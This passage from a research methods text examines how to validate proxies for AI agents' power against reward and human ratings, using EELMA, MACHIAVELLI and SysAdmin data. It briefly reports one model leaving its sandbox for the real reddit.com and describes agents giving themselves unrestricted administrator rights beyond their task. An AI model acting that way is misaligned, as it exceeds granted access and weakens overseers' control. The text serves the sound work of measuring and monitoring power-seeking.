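With three points, even a correlation of 0.94 is unremarkable, because three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers reach it about one time in nine, and reach 0.83 about one time in five. The only consistent result across the three sites is that GPT-4o leads on both measures. The two measures rank the other models, o3 and GPT-4o-mini, in opposite orders on GitLab and Reddit. The orders match on the administration site, but only because of a 0.006-bit difference between the two models, which is well within the variation between seeds.

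The result also depends on the discounting. o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o on Reddit and on the administration site but generally took longer, so its discounted reward was lower. With plain success rates, the correlations on those two sites almost disappear. Rewarding speed is reasonable, but a claim that empowerment tracks capability in general should hold under both measures.

Pooling the sites gives more data points but a weaker correlation. With a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, there are 16 combinations of model and site, and the Spearman correlation is 0.39. The standard 95% confidence interval, about −0.13 to 0.74, is too narrow because the same four models appear on every site. Pooling also mixes differences between models with differences between sites. For instance, GPT-4o on Reddit has the highest score of the twelve published averages but only the seventh-highest reward.

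None of these points represents a single page or action, so a proxy could rank models correctly by their averages and still be useless for deciding which of one agent's actions deserve attention. To use the proxy for monitoring, an analyst needs correlations across moments within runs, for example between a page's score and the number of different tasks the agent can complete from there.

### Simpler measures of diversity

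A score based on how actions affect future states might only measure how varied an agent's behaviour is. Song and colleagues therefore compared EELMA with five simpler measures, using each measure's Spearman correlation with discounted reward. They ran the comparison on WebArena and on τ-bench, where agents use tools to help users with airline and retail requests.

| Measure | WebArena, 16 points | τ-bench, 6 points |
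|---|---|---|
| EELMA | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Visitation entropy (how evenly visits spread over states) | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Action entropy (how unpredictable the actions are) | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| State coverage | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that are unique | −0.38 | 0.60 |

EELMA has the highest correlation in both columns. But 0.16 is well within the interval around 0.39, and the second column covers only three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, in two domains. Of the 720 possible orderings of six items, 49 correlate with a fixed ranking at 0.71 or more, so a random ranking would do as well about 7% of the time. Swapping two neighbouring items in one ranking could produce the gap between 0.71 and 0.60. Song and colleagues rightly call the τ-bench values descriptive.

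The comparison shows which measure best predicts reward, but not how much of EELMA's score reflects the diversity of the agent's actions. Some overlap is unavoidable because an action can't carry more information about the future than it contains. A more direct test would hold diversity fixed and change how much control the agent has. The analyst could disable half the buttons on a site, replay action sequences from the original runs so that action entropy stays the same, and see whether the score falls.

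### Where the relation broke down

In τ-bench's retail tasks, the models performed so badly that there was little success to predict. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls, which raised the diversity measures but not the number of tasks completed. Song and colleagues treat retail as a failure case and advise caution whenever performance is very low.

Invalid calls could also inflate an information measure. If an error message repeats the faulty command, the action predicts the next text perfectly even though it changed nothing else. WebArena poses a similar risk because the prompt at each step lists the agent's previous action. An analyst should remove these repeated commands and actions before scoring the text, or check how much the scores change without them.

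Qwen2.5-32B failed in a different way. In 43 of its 106 runs on the copy of Reddit, it left the sandbox for outside addresses, more than twice the rate of any other model. Over half of these visits were to the real reddit.com. Song and colleagues attribute the behaviour to confusion between the copy and the original, though they also call it jailbreaking. Leaving the sandbox doesn't help with the task, but an agent that can reach the open internet has more options than one confined to a copy of Reddit, so a high power score with a low reward might be correct here.

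On the shop site, reward and empowerment were unrelated. Song and colleagues suggest this is because tasks such as finding the price range of a printer depend on reasoning about numbers, and the agents already had plenty of control. That may be true, but the three models in the tables succeeded 29, 24 and 28 times in 187 attempts. No proxy could have correlated reliably with such small differences in reward, so the shop results are weak evidence either way.

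### Why reward tests capability more than power

An agent can complete many web tasks without controlling anything. If the task is to report a price, an agent with read-only access and good arithmetic does better than an administrator who misreads the page. An agent with full rights to a site still gets no reward if it ignores its instructions. Reward therefore depends on how well the agent reads, reasons and follows instructions, as well as on its access. The WebArena comparisons mostly vary these abilities, by changing the model while keeping the sites and tasks the same.

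EELMA's score reflects some of the same abilities. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, GPT-4o-mini's effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, although the rules and available moves had not changed. Effective empowerment can legitimately depend on ability, but this means that a more capable model can raise both the score and the reward without gaining any new rights. High ability can also lower the score. An agent that always takes the best route to its answer has little effective empowerment, like the player in Wilson and colleagues' open-goal example.

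The theory linking empowerment to reward is weaker than the correlations suggest. Song and colleagues adapt a proof that an agent's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of its effective empowerment. The proof assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses better actions more often. A benchmark that rewards a few specific answers breaks the first assumption. The result is also only a lower bound, so an agent with almost no empowerment may still earn a high reward.

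*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a related bound. Suppose an agent learns a randomly drawn reward function and picks the one of its skills that best suits that function. If the draw doesn't favor any state, the agent's average reward is at least about half the information, in nats, that its choice of skill carries about future states. But the bound doesn't rank states by the average reward they allow. In one example, which resembles states A and B earlier, the state with fewer but more reliable outcomes has higher empowerment but allows lower average reward.

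If the rewards favour certain states, the guarantee no longer holds at all. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. For instance, an agent might be able to change the layout and colours of every page on a shop's website when all its tasks concern prices. Its reward would be low, but a high proxy score for its control over the site would still be correct.

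To check a proxy for power against task results, an analyst can keep the model fixed and vary its permissions, for example by having it attempt the same tasks with a read-only account, an editor's account and an administrator's account. On tasks that need only reading, reward should stay about the same while a proxy for empowerment or POWER rises with each level of access. Measuring effective empowerment also requires giving the agent a wide range of tasks that make it use the extra rights. The analyst then compares the proxy's score with the number of different tasks the agent can complete from a given page, including tasks nobody has assigned to it.

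## Collecting human ratings of power

Before recruiting raters, an analyst has to decide which human judgment the proxy should match. When the shop agent finds a password and logs in, the analyst can ask people how much power it now has, how much it gained by logging in, or whether it was seeking power. One person could sensibly answer that the agent has a lot of power and gained a lot by logging in, but that it wasn't seeking power, since the task required a login.

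### What to rate

POWER and empowerment are properties of states, so human ratings used to validate them should also be of states. The rater looks at a situation and judges what the agent could do from there, regardless of what it does next. To rate a change in power, the rater compares the situations before and after an event, which is often easier because most of the situation stays the same.

People who rate changes in power need a rule for what counts as a gain. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models help with requests that would shift power, provides one. Under its rule, a party gains power if it ends up with durably greater capacity in at least one of eight domains, such as wealth, rank or legal standing. Outperforming a rival doesn't reduce the rival's power, and a gain that depends on a further step doesn't count. The rule still leaves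 the password case unclear, because an agent that has read the password can now get in, but only by taking another step. Instructions to raters should settle such cases with examples.

The annotators for *SysAdmin* labeled power-seeking by looking for actions beyond what the task required. For example, if the task is to create an account that can only read logs, an agent that also gives itself unrestricted administrator rights would count as power-seeking. These labels can't validate a proxy that scores states, because an agent can gain a lot of power just by following instructions.

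### What to ask

Different questions about power correspond to different quantities:

| Question | Closest quantity |
|---|---|
| How many different outcomes could the agent reliably bring about? | Empowerment |
| How well could it do at whatever goal someone gave it? | POWER |
| How many of these listed goals could it reach, and how surely? | Goal attainment |
| How much difference will its choices make, given how it usually behaves? | Effective empowerment |
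| How much could it change what other people do or how they fare? | Influence over others |
| Was it wrong to do this? | None of these |

The table omits "How much control does the agent have?" because raters could take it to mean any of the three kinds of control that Wilson and colleagues distinguish: the control the environment allows, the control the agent believes it has, or the control actually available to it. A question about control should therefore specify what the agent knows.

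Raters may also imagine an agent that reacts to events, which the standard empowerment calculation does not allow. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a version in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. This version is the better reference if raters assume that the agent can change its plans.

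Influence over others is ambiguous too. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) contrasts two traditions, one in which having power means being favoured and another in which it means being able to favour others. A rich heir with no say in the family firm has power only in the first sense. To measure influence, researchers should therefore ask raters what the agent could do to other people, not how much it benefits from them.

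Wrongness is the easiest of these to confuse with power. Stealing a small sum is wrong but brings little power, while a promotion earned honestly can bring a lot. Martorell and colleagues left words about injury and suffering out of their requests so that tone wouldn't affect the results, and their imagined users never give reasons for their requests. Someone writing descriptions for raters can do the same. Asking raters about wrongness separately also lets the analyst check whether the power ratings merely follow moral disapproval.

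Each question should ask about one thing. *Cortex* (2026) has a language model score answers on a single scale from 1 to 4 according to whether they show a desire to become more powerful or acknowledge the value of having power to influence people or decisions. An answer that explains why governments need authority acknowledges the value of power without showing any desire for it, so a middling score is hard to interpret.

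### What raters need to see

A screenshot of a web page doesn't show what its buttons do. If raters have to guess, their ratings depend on their knowledge of websites as well as on the agent's power. The analyst should list the available actions and where each one leads, and give any uncertainty as a frequency, such as "the login works 9 times out of 10".

Raters also need to know how far ahead to think. In the two-room grid described earlier, two raters could rank the doorway and the centre of a room differently only because one is thinking further ahead, so the question should include a horizon, such as "within the next three moves".

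The description should cover what could happen from the state and leave out what the agent did next. A rater who knows that the agent later deleted the shop may judge the earlier page by that outcome. Raters also shouldn't see the proxy's score. The *SysAdmin* annotators saw the agent's commands and written reasoning, which makes sense for judging whether the agent was seeking power, but the reasoning can distract someone who is judging only a state.

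A few test items can show whether raters have understood the task. One can be based on Heitzig and Potham's axiom that an unreachable goal adds no power. The analyst shows raters the same page twice, once with an extra button that the instructions describe as permanently disabled. If ratings rise with the extra button, raters are counting what's on the page instead of judging what the agent can do.

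### Scales, pairs and who should rate

On a seven-point scale, each rater scores each state once, so the work is quick. But people use scales differently, and one person's 5 can be another's 3. Paired comparisons avoid this by asking which of two states gives the agent more power. A common way to turn the answers into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

Chance that a rater picks state i over state j = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

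Here u is a state's score. If 75% of raters pick state i over state j, i's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than j's. The main drawback of paired comparisons is the number of pairs, since 20 states make 190. They also can't show whether even the top state gives the agent much power. Raters need the option of answering "about equal", because exact values are often tied. A reasonable compromise is to have raters score all the states on a scale and compare pairs only among the states whose order matters most.

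Whether lay raters are good enough depends on the environment. Lay raters can learn the rules of a small grid in a few minutes and take a short quiz on them. But most people don't know what editing a Linux permissions file allows an agent to do. *SysAdmin* used two graduate researchers in AI safety with software engineering backgrounds, who could follow the commands.

Experts on power-seeking, however, may know the formula for empowerment and count reachable states instead of giving an ordinary judgment. Their ratings would then agree with the formula only because they had applied it. For a shop's website, people who administer such sites would be better raters. The analyst can also have lay raters score some of the same states to see whether expertise changes how the states are ranked.

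### The MACHIAVELLI power labels

Instead of collecting new ratings, an analyst might use labels that already exist. MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, contains 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and chooses what to do. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on it and described its power labels. The labels cover physical energy in watts, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. For each playthrough, the score adds up all four labels over every scene:

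Power = sum over scenes of (energy + money + well-being + social influence)

An agent's score is its average over several playthroughs.

Adding the labels assumes that one unit of each is worth the same amount of power. If the game recorded money in cents instead of dollars, money would count a hundred times as much. Mujtaba and colleagues report scores as percentages of a random player's score, which removes the units from each label but doesn't change how much each one contributes to the total. Addition also assumes that the sources don't depend on each other, but money may be worth little to a player nobody will trade with. Martorell and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting each request to one domain.

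Summing over scenes also tends to give longer playthroughs higher totals. An agent that Mujtaba and colleagues trained to collect points scored 164% of the random player's total for power. On each of the 15 individual labels for power and harm, including killing, spying and trespassing, it scored between 130% and 197% of the random player's total. The agent may have become more powerful and more harmful, but longer playthroughs alone could raise every total. Dividing by the number of scenes would help separate these explanations.

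The larger difference from a rating of future options is that the labels describe what happens after an action rather than what the player could do next. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) takes the label for an action from the scene that follows it. A player who spends all their money on a ship has less money but can now sail to any port, so a rater who judged future options would probably score the purchase as a gain. Each choice in these games has a fixed result, so an analyst could count the scenes a player can reach within a few choices and check how often that count agrees with the label. The count would need to account for anything the game remembers, such as items the player carries.

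Mujtaba and colleagues evaluated agents against expert labels but trained their classifiers on crowdworkers' labels, after discarding cases where the workers didn't reach a consensus. Discarding these cases can help a classifier learn, but a study of whether people agree about power needs them.

### How well people perceive control

Human ratings can validate a measure of empowerment only if people notice what empowerment measures. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated two parts of empowerment, controllability and variability. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned a star placed in a slot into another star. One machine produced a different size of star for each slot, another produced the same size for every slot, and the third produced a random size.

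Participants then chose which machine to keep, either to "work to make new things" or to play with. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages and test statistics. The paper reports that 66.7% of adults kept the random machine for work, but its statistics match 6.67%, or 8 people.

| Machine | Empowerment | Adults, work | Adults, play | Children, work | Children, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
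| Size depends on slot | 1.58 bits | 90 | 71 | 39 | 25 |
| Always the same size | 0 bits | 22 | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| Random size | 0 bits | 8 | 24 | 16 | 28 |

For work, both groups favoured the only machine with any empowerment, so people respond to a combination of variety and control. But the other two machines both have zero bits of empowerment, because the choice of slot makes no difference in either. Among adults who kept one of those two for work, 22 chose the reliable machine and 8 the random one. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would have less than a 2% chance of occurring. Raters may therefore credit an agent with control when the outcome is predictable, even if the agent can't change it.

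Preferences also depended on the purpose. When it was play, adults' preference for the most empowering machine was weaker and children's disappeared, although the machines were the same. Participants were choosing what to keep rather than rating control, but the results suggest that raters may each assume a different purpose if the question is vague.

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. One let them control a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked which machine to keep for making things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine. For making things brighter, 71% and 88% chose the brightness machine. Both machines have the same total empowerment, so if the proxy covers only some features, the rating question has to specify what the agent controls.

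Control is harder to detect when it changes over time. Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, gave 90 people aged 8 to 25 a task in which they flew between three islands with two pilots. One pilot flew to a destination determined by the colour of the plane the participant chose, while the other followed a fixed route regardless of the choice. The pilots switched without warning 11 times over 360 flights. After every six flights, participants predicted where two planes would go and said which pilot was flying.

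Both pilots followed their rule equally often, 90% of the time in some runs and 80% in others, so participants couldn't identify the controllable pilot from the flights' predictability alone. Accuracy rose with age on both questions. It was also higher when participants had control, which Raab and colleagues interpret as a bias towards believing in control. Participants who predicted better also tended to identify the pilot correctly, so their explicit judgments of control reflected what they had learned about the environment.

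With two planes to choose from, the controllable pilot gave participants about 0.67 bits of empowerment in the 90% runs and 0.45 bits in the 80% runs. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Participants only had to say whether they had control, so the result doesn't show whether they could have noticed the drop in empowerment. A study of power ratings should test this by varying the reliability of actions in small steps.

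Because of the bias towards control, rating studies should include states where the agent's actions do nothing, to check whether raters give them the lowest scores. Raab and colleagues also found that working memory partly explained the improvement with age, so the rules should stay on screen while people rate. In Yiu and colleagues' first study, only 81% of adults and 46% of children chose the right slot to make an extra small star, even with all the earlier stars in view.

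Data on people's behaviour can't replace their ratings of power. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) calculated empowerment from how people explored. Those figures describe where people went, but not how much power they thought an agent would have there.

### Whether raters agree

If raters disagree about the same states, a proxy can't agree closely with all of them. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters give the same label, but this is misleading when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

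kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose raters X and Y each label 100 actions as power-seeking or not, in two different datasets:

| | Rare positives | Common positives |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 46 |
| Only X says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only Y says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Both say no | 90 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
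| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the dataset with rare positives, each rater says yes to 6 actions. By chance, both would say yes 0.06 × 0.06 of the time and both would say no 0.94 × 0.94 of the time, for a total chance agreement of 0.887. Their observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Someone who answered "no" to everything without reading it would agree with X 94% of the time, more often than Y does, but would have a kappa of zero.

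Kappa has its own weakness, since its value depends on how common the label is. Suppose two raters each catch 95% of real cases and wrongly flag 3% of the others, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.85 if half the cases are real and 0.36 if only 2% are. A kappa from a balanced sample therefore doesn't apply to logs in which power-seeking is rare. Reports should give the full table of both raters' labels, or at least how often one rater says yes when the other does.

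Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, the disagreement is usually the squared difference between two ratings.

Averaging over raters reduces noise. If single ratings from different people correlate at 0.4, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 5 × 0.4/(1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.77, by the Spearman-Brown formula. But averaging can hide real disagreement, so the analyst should keep the individual ratings.

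### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of states at little cost, but the analyst has to show that its ratings match people's. This requires cases that people have rated using the same question and information as the model. *SysAdmin* revised the prompts of its over-strict judge, which is sensible, but cases used to improve a prompt can't also provide a fair test of it.

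Checking a judge against human ratings is harder when the label is rare. The *SysAdmin* judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking. Two annotators reviewed all 51, plus 51 randomly chosen tasks that it hadn't flagged. They rejected 11 of the flags and agreed with the judge on the other 91 tasks, or 89%. The researchers then assumed that the judge was right about all 2,749 unflagged tasks, which raised agreement to 99.6% and kappa from 0.78 to 0.88.

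The researchers used these results to correct the judge's overall rate:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of benign tasks that the judge leaves unflagged, and sensitivity is the share of power-seeking tasks that it flags. In the 102 reviewed tasks, specificity is 51/62, or 82%, which would give an impossible corrected rate of −19%. The rate comes out negative because flagged tasks make up half of the reviewed sample but under 2% of all tasks. Weighting the sample to match the full set gives a specificity of 99.6% and a corrected rate of 1.4%.

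Sensitivity is less certain, because finding no missed cases among 51 unflagged tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 5.7%. Across 2,749 tasks, that would be about 157 missed cases, four times as many as the annotators confirmed. The researchers also found no missed cases when they reviewed more unflagged tasks, which lowers this upper limit. About 200 reviews without a miss would lower it to 40 cases.

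Applying one correction to every model also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each. But the researchers noticed that some of the behaviour the judge flagged in Gemini models was hallucination, such as starting a task that nobody had assigned. If false alarms are concentrated in one model, a shared correction subtracts too little from that model's rate and too much from the others'.

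A language model's agreement with human raters means little unless we also know how well the raters agree with each other. Martorell and colleagues had three annotators label each of 60 responses as a refusal or not. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.62, while the language model judge's kappa with their majority label was 0.77. These labels concern refusal, but the same comparison applies to ratings of power.

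The judge's higher kappa doesn't show that it is better than a person, because a majority label contains less noise than one person's label, so anyone should agree with it more closely. If the annotators are equally accurate, their errors are independent and about half the responses are refusals, a kappa of 0.62 between annotators implies that each is right 89% of the time and the majority 97%. Another person of the same ability would then have a kappa of about 0.74 with the majority, which is close to the judge's 0.77, especially with only 60 responses. A direct comparison would leave out one annotator at a time and measure how well that person and the judge each agree with the others.

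Agreement between language models isn't a substitute for human ratings. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 chatbots for harmful social behaviour such as flattery and encouraging dependence. Replacing the language model used as judge with either of two others barely changed the chatbots' ranking, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.96. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but all three judges could share a mistake. Averages over thousands of checks can also agree closely when individual judgments don't, so Huang and colleagues checked their judge against people separately.

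Some evidence suggests that language models can apply a written definition of power. Martorell and colleagues gave a model their definitions and a sample of 144 requests. In 94% of cases, against 33% by chance, it correctly identified whether the user would gain power, someone else would lose it, or both. However, language models had written the requests to fit those definitions, so the test shows that one model can identify which definition another model wrote a request to fit.

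A language model that rates web pages may respond to the same surface cues as the proxy, such as the words "admin" and "password". To test this, the analyst can have people and the model rate two versions of each page, one with those words and one with neutral names for the same functions. If the neutral names lower the model's ratings but not people's, the model's agreement with the proxy may reflect vocabulary more than power.

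## Comparing the proxy with human ratings

An analyst should compare ratings of a page with the proxy's score for that page. If raters judged how much power a login added, the analyst should compare those ratings with the score after the login minus the score before it.

EELMA also scores individual actions, but those scores don't measure gains in power. An action can score high just because it is rare, as walking into a box does in Song and colleagues' grid. If an agent on the toy website's orders page closes the session one time in twenty, that action's exact one-step score is 4.3 bits, even though it reduces the agent's empowerment from two bits to zero. Correlating action scores with rated gains in power would therefore make even a perfect estimator look faulty.

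Gains are also harder to measure than levels. If the ratings before and after an event each have reliability r and correlate with each other at c, their difference has reliability

(r − c)/(1 − c)

provided that both vary equally and their errors are independent. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the result is 0.5. If the proxy's differences are just as noisy, the two sets of differences should correlate at no more than 0.5, even if both track the same gains. Asking raters about the change directly avoids subtracting one noisy rating from another, though the proxy's differences stay noisy.

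In a small environment, the analyst can also compare the ratings with exact values. All three correlations are worth computing, because two of them don't determine the third. If a proxy correlates at 0.9 with the exact values, and the exact values correlate at 0.8 with the ratings, the proxy's correlation with the ratings can be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. That correlation is near the bottom of the range if the proxy tends to be too high on the states that raters underrate.

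### Ranking states within each environment

Pooling states from several environments can hide complete disagreement. Here are six states with made-up scores:

| State | Environment | Proxy (bits) | Mean rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grid | 0.1 | 3 |
| B | Grid | 0.2 | 2 |
| C | Grid | 0.3 | 1 |
| D | Website | 0.5 | 6 |
| E | Website | 0.6 | 5 |
| F | Website | 0.7 | 4 |

Within each environment, the proxy ranks the states in the opposite order from the raters, so Spearman's coefficient is −1. Over all six states it is +0.54, because the proxy and the raters both rank the website's states above the grid's. Pooling can also hide good agreement within environments if raters judge each state relative to others in the same environment.

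Counting pairs avoids this. The analyst takes every pair of states from the same environment that have different mean ratings, checks whether the proxy orders them the same way the ratings do, and adds up the matches across environments. In the table, the proxy orders none of the six pairs correctly.

Comparing environments with each other is a separate task, in which each environment supplies only one data point. A study with two websites therefore can't show whether a proxy ranks websites correctly.

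### Allowing for repeated raters and scenarios

Suppose 20 raters each rate the same 30 pages, and the pages' average ratings correlate with the proxy at 0.5. The sample size is the 30 pages, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. Treating the 600 ratings as independent data points would wrongly narrow the interval to about 0.44 to 0.56. The uncertainty is even larger if several pages come from the same run, or if the analyst wants the result to hold for other raters.

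A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can account for all of this:

1. Draw 20 raters at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw runs in the same way, and keep all the rated pages from each run.
3. Average the ratings and recompute the agreement within each environment, leaving out pairs that consist of two copies of the same page.
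4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* when they compared 53 language models. They resampled whole families of models instead of single models because models from one family tend to score alike.

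The analyst should use the same resamples to put intervals on differences between correlations. The analyst often mainly needs to know whether a proxy correlates more strongly with rated power than with rated harm, and can't tell this from a separate interval for each correlation.

### A table that separates power from harm and novelty

A proxy can agree with power ratings because it measures something that often accompanies power. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this with a multitrait-multimethod table. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and tabulate all the correlations.

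For a power proxy, the traits could be power, harm and novelty, and the methods could be computation and human ratings. On a shop's website, computed harm might be the number of other people's records that the agent has altered, and computed novelty might be how rarely earlier runs reached the page. People answer a separate question about each trait. Suppose the correlations for a proxy, called A, come out like this:

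| | Proxy A | Computed harm | Computed novelty | Rated power | Rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed harm | 0.30 | | | | |
| Computed novelty | 0.25 | 0.10 | | | |
| Rated power | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | | |
| Rated harm | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | |
| Rated novelty | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Campbell and Fiske first require that two methods of measuring the same trait agree. Here they do, with correlations of 0.60 for power, 0.70 for harm and 0.55 for novelty. These correlations should also be higher than those between different traits. Proxy A meets this requirement because it correlates at 0.60 with rated power but only at 0.25 with rated harm and 0.15 with rated novelty.

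The table also shows how much of a correlation comes from using the same method twice. Rated power and rated harm correlate at 0.50, but the correlation is only 0.25 to 0.30 when one of them is computed and the other rated. People who disapprove of what an agent did may be rating it high on both power and harm. The analyst can check this by having different people rate each one. If the correlation drops, the excess came from individual raters' habits. If it stays at 0.50, people in general may see harmful situations as powerful ones, or both ratings may reflect something that the computed measures miss.

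Now suppose the analyst tests a second proxy, B, on the same pages with the same ratings:

| Correlation with | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Rated harm | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Rated novelty | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Computed harm | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Computed novelty | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Rated power, with rated harm held constant | 0.57 | 0.04 |

Proxy B tracks harm. On its own, its correlation of 0.35 with rated power might pass for modest support, and with 60 pages it would be statistically significant. But harmful pages also tend to get higher power ratings, and that explains nearly all of it. The last row uses the partial correlation,

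(r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

where 1 is the proxy, 2 is rated power and 3 is rated harm. For proxy B, the numerator is 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.50, or 0.025. Holding a noisy harm rating constant doesn't remove all the influence of harm, so a small positive partial correlation wouldn't rescue the proxy.

Novelty needs the same attention, particularly for action scores, since even exact ones could correlate strongly with rated novelty.

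If nearly every page in the sample that shows a powerful agent also shows a harmful one, no analysis can separate power from harm. The sample therefore needs some pages where the agent has full administrator rights but has only looked at the settings, and others where it has a read-only account but has leaked a customer's address. The sample also has to be large enough. With 60 independent pages, the gap of 0.35 between proxy A's correlations with rated power and rated harm would have a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.57. With 20 pages, the interval would include zero.

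### How such checks turned out for 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They ran their 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. They labelled the rest by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models.

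Benchmarks for the same capability generally correlated with each other, but they correlated about as strongly with benchmarks for other capabilities, so their scores couldn't separate reasoning from knowledge, for example. Among safety benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection, many pairs that supposedly measure the same thing had correlations near or below zero.

Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a concept and whether they share a scoring format. Sharing a format mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and slightly negative for concept.

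If one language model supplied both the power ratings and the harm ratings, the two would share a method, and some of their correlation would come from the judge. This is a reason not to use one model for both. In a multitrait-multimethod table, a language model's ratings should count as a third method alongside computation and human ratings.

The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ fits reasoning better than bias, using a relabelling statistic. This is a benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks for a rival concept minus its average correlation with other benchmarks for its own concept. With reasoning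 as the rival, the statistic for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so the rankings fit "reasoning" better than "bias".

Some benchmarks fail this check, but OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, passes. Its values against three capability concepts were between −0.62 and −0.52, so it clearly fits its own label better than it fits those concepts.

An analyst can compute the same statistic for a power proxy, using only human ratings so that a shared method can't affect it. With harm as the rival, it is 0.25 − 0.60, or −0.35, for proxy A and +0.30 for proxy B. Unlike Desai and colleagues, the analyst has to keep the sign of each correlation. Ignoring the sign is sensible when a benchmark might be scored in reverse, but a power proxy that correlated at −0.6 with rated power would tend to give higher scores where people saw less power.

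These results don't directly test any measure of power, because none of the seven safety concepts was power and no one rated the models' answers for this purpose. Desai and colleagues also point out that weak agreement may mean that a concept has several parts, in which case both benchmarks could be sound. Power could easily be such a concept. A proxy for access to a website may have little to do with ratings of influence over its staff, so the analyst should examine questions about access and influence separately before averaging them.

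General ability can also confound the comparison, because a strong model tends to do well on everything. Time can similarly confound comparisons between pages. The agent has done more by late in a run, so power and harm may both be higher for that reason alone. Comparing pages from the same step of different runs removes that effect.

### Why totals for whole agents don't help

Power and harm can look identical when each data point is an agent. Mujtaba and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI totals for five agents: a random player, an agent trained to collect points, a version of it trained with penalties for harm, and two language-model agents. Across these five, total power and total harm to other characters have a Pearson correlation of 0.999. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the agent trained for points, which is far above the rest on both measures. Spearman's coefficient, which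 uses only the agents' ranks, is just 0.6.

The two totals also overlap by definition. One of the four sources in the power score is influence on other characters' well-being, and the harm score counts the scenes in which the agent reduces that well-being. A proxy that tracked harm would therefore match part of the power score automatically. A fair test on these games would leave the well-being label out of the power total and compare individual choices, where an agent can gain money or status without hurting anyone.

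### A language-model detector on MACHIAVELLI's power labels

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did compare individual choices. Jev is a commercial model that answers set questions about a text with probabilities instead of writing a reply. The paper tests how well Jev detects ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including power-seeking. The power-seeking test uses scenes from MACHIAVELLI with two options each, and the game's annotations flag one option as having more power-related consequences. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, picked an option in each scene, and the label records whether it picked the flagged one.

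Jev received the scene and both options but not Llama's choice. It gave the probability that each option was misbehaviour, and a program turned these probabilities into a score for the option Llama had picked. We measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Labels | General question | Best specific question | Classifier trained on word frequencies |
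|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.728 | 0.831 | 0.549 |
| Harm | 0.879 | 0.909 | 0.552 |

The general question worked much better for harm than for power, as we would expect if power and misbehaviour are different things. The classifier in the last column was trained on the labels and still did barely better than chance, so Jev can't have reached 0.831 just by picking up on certain words.

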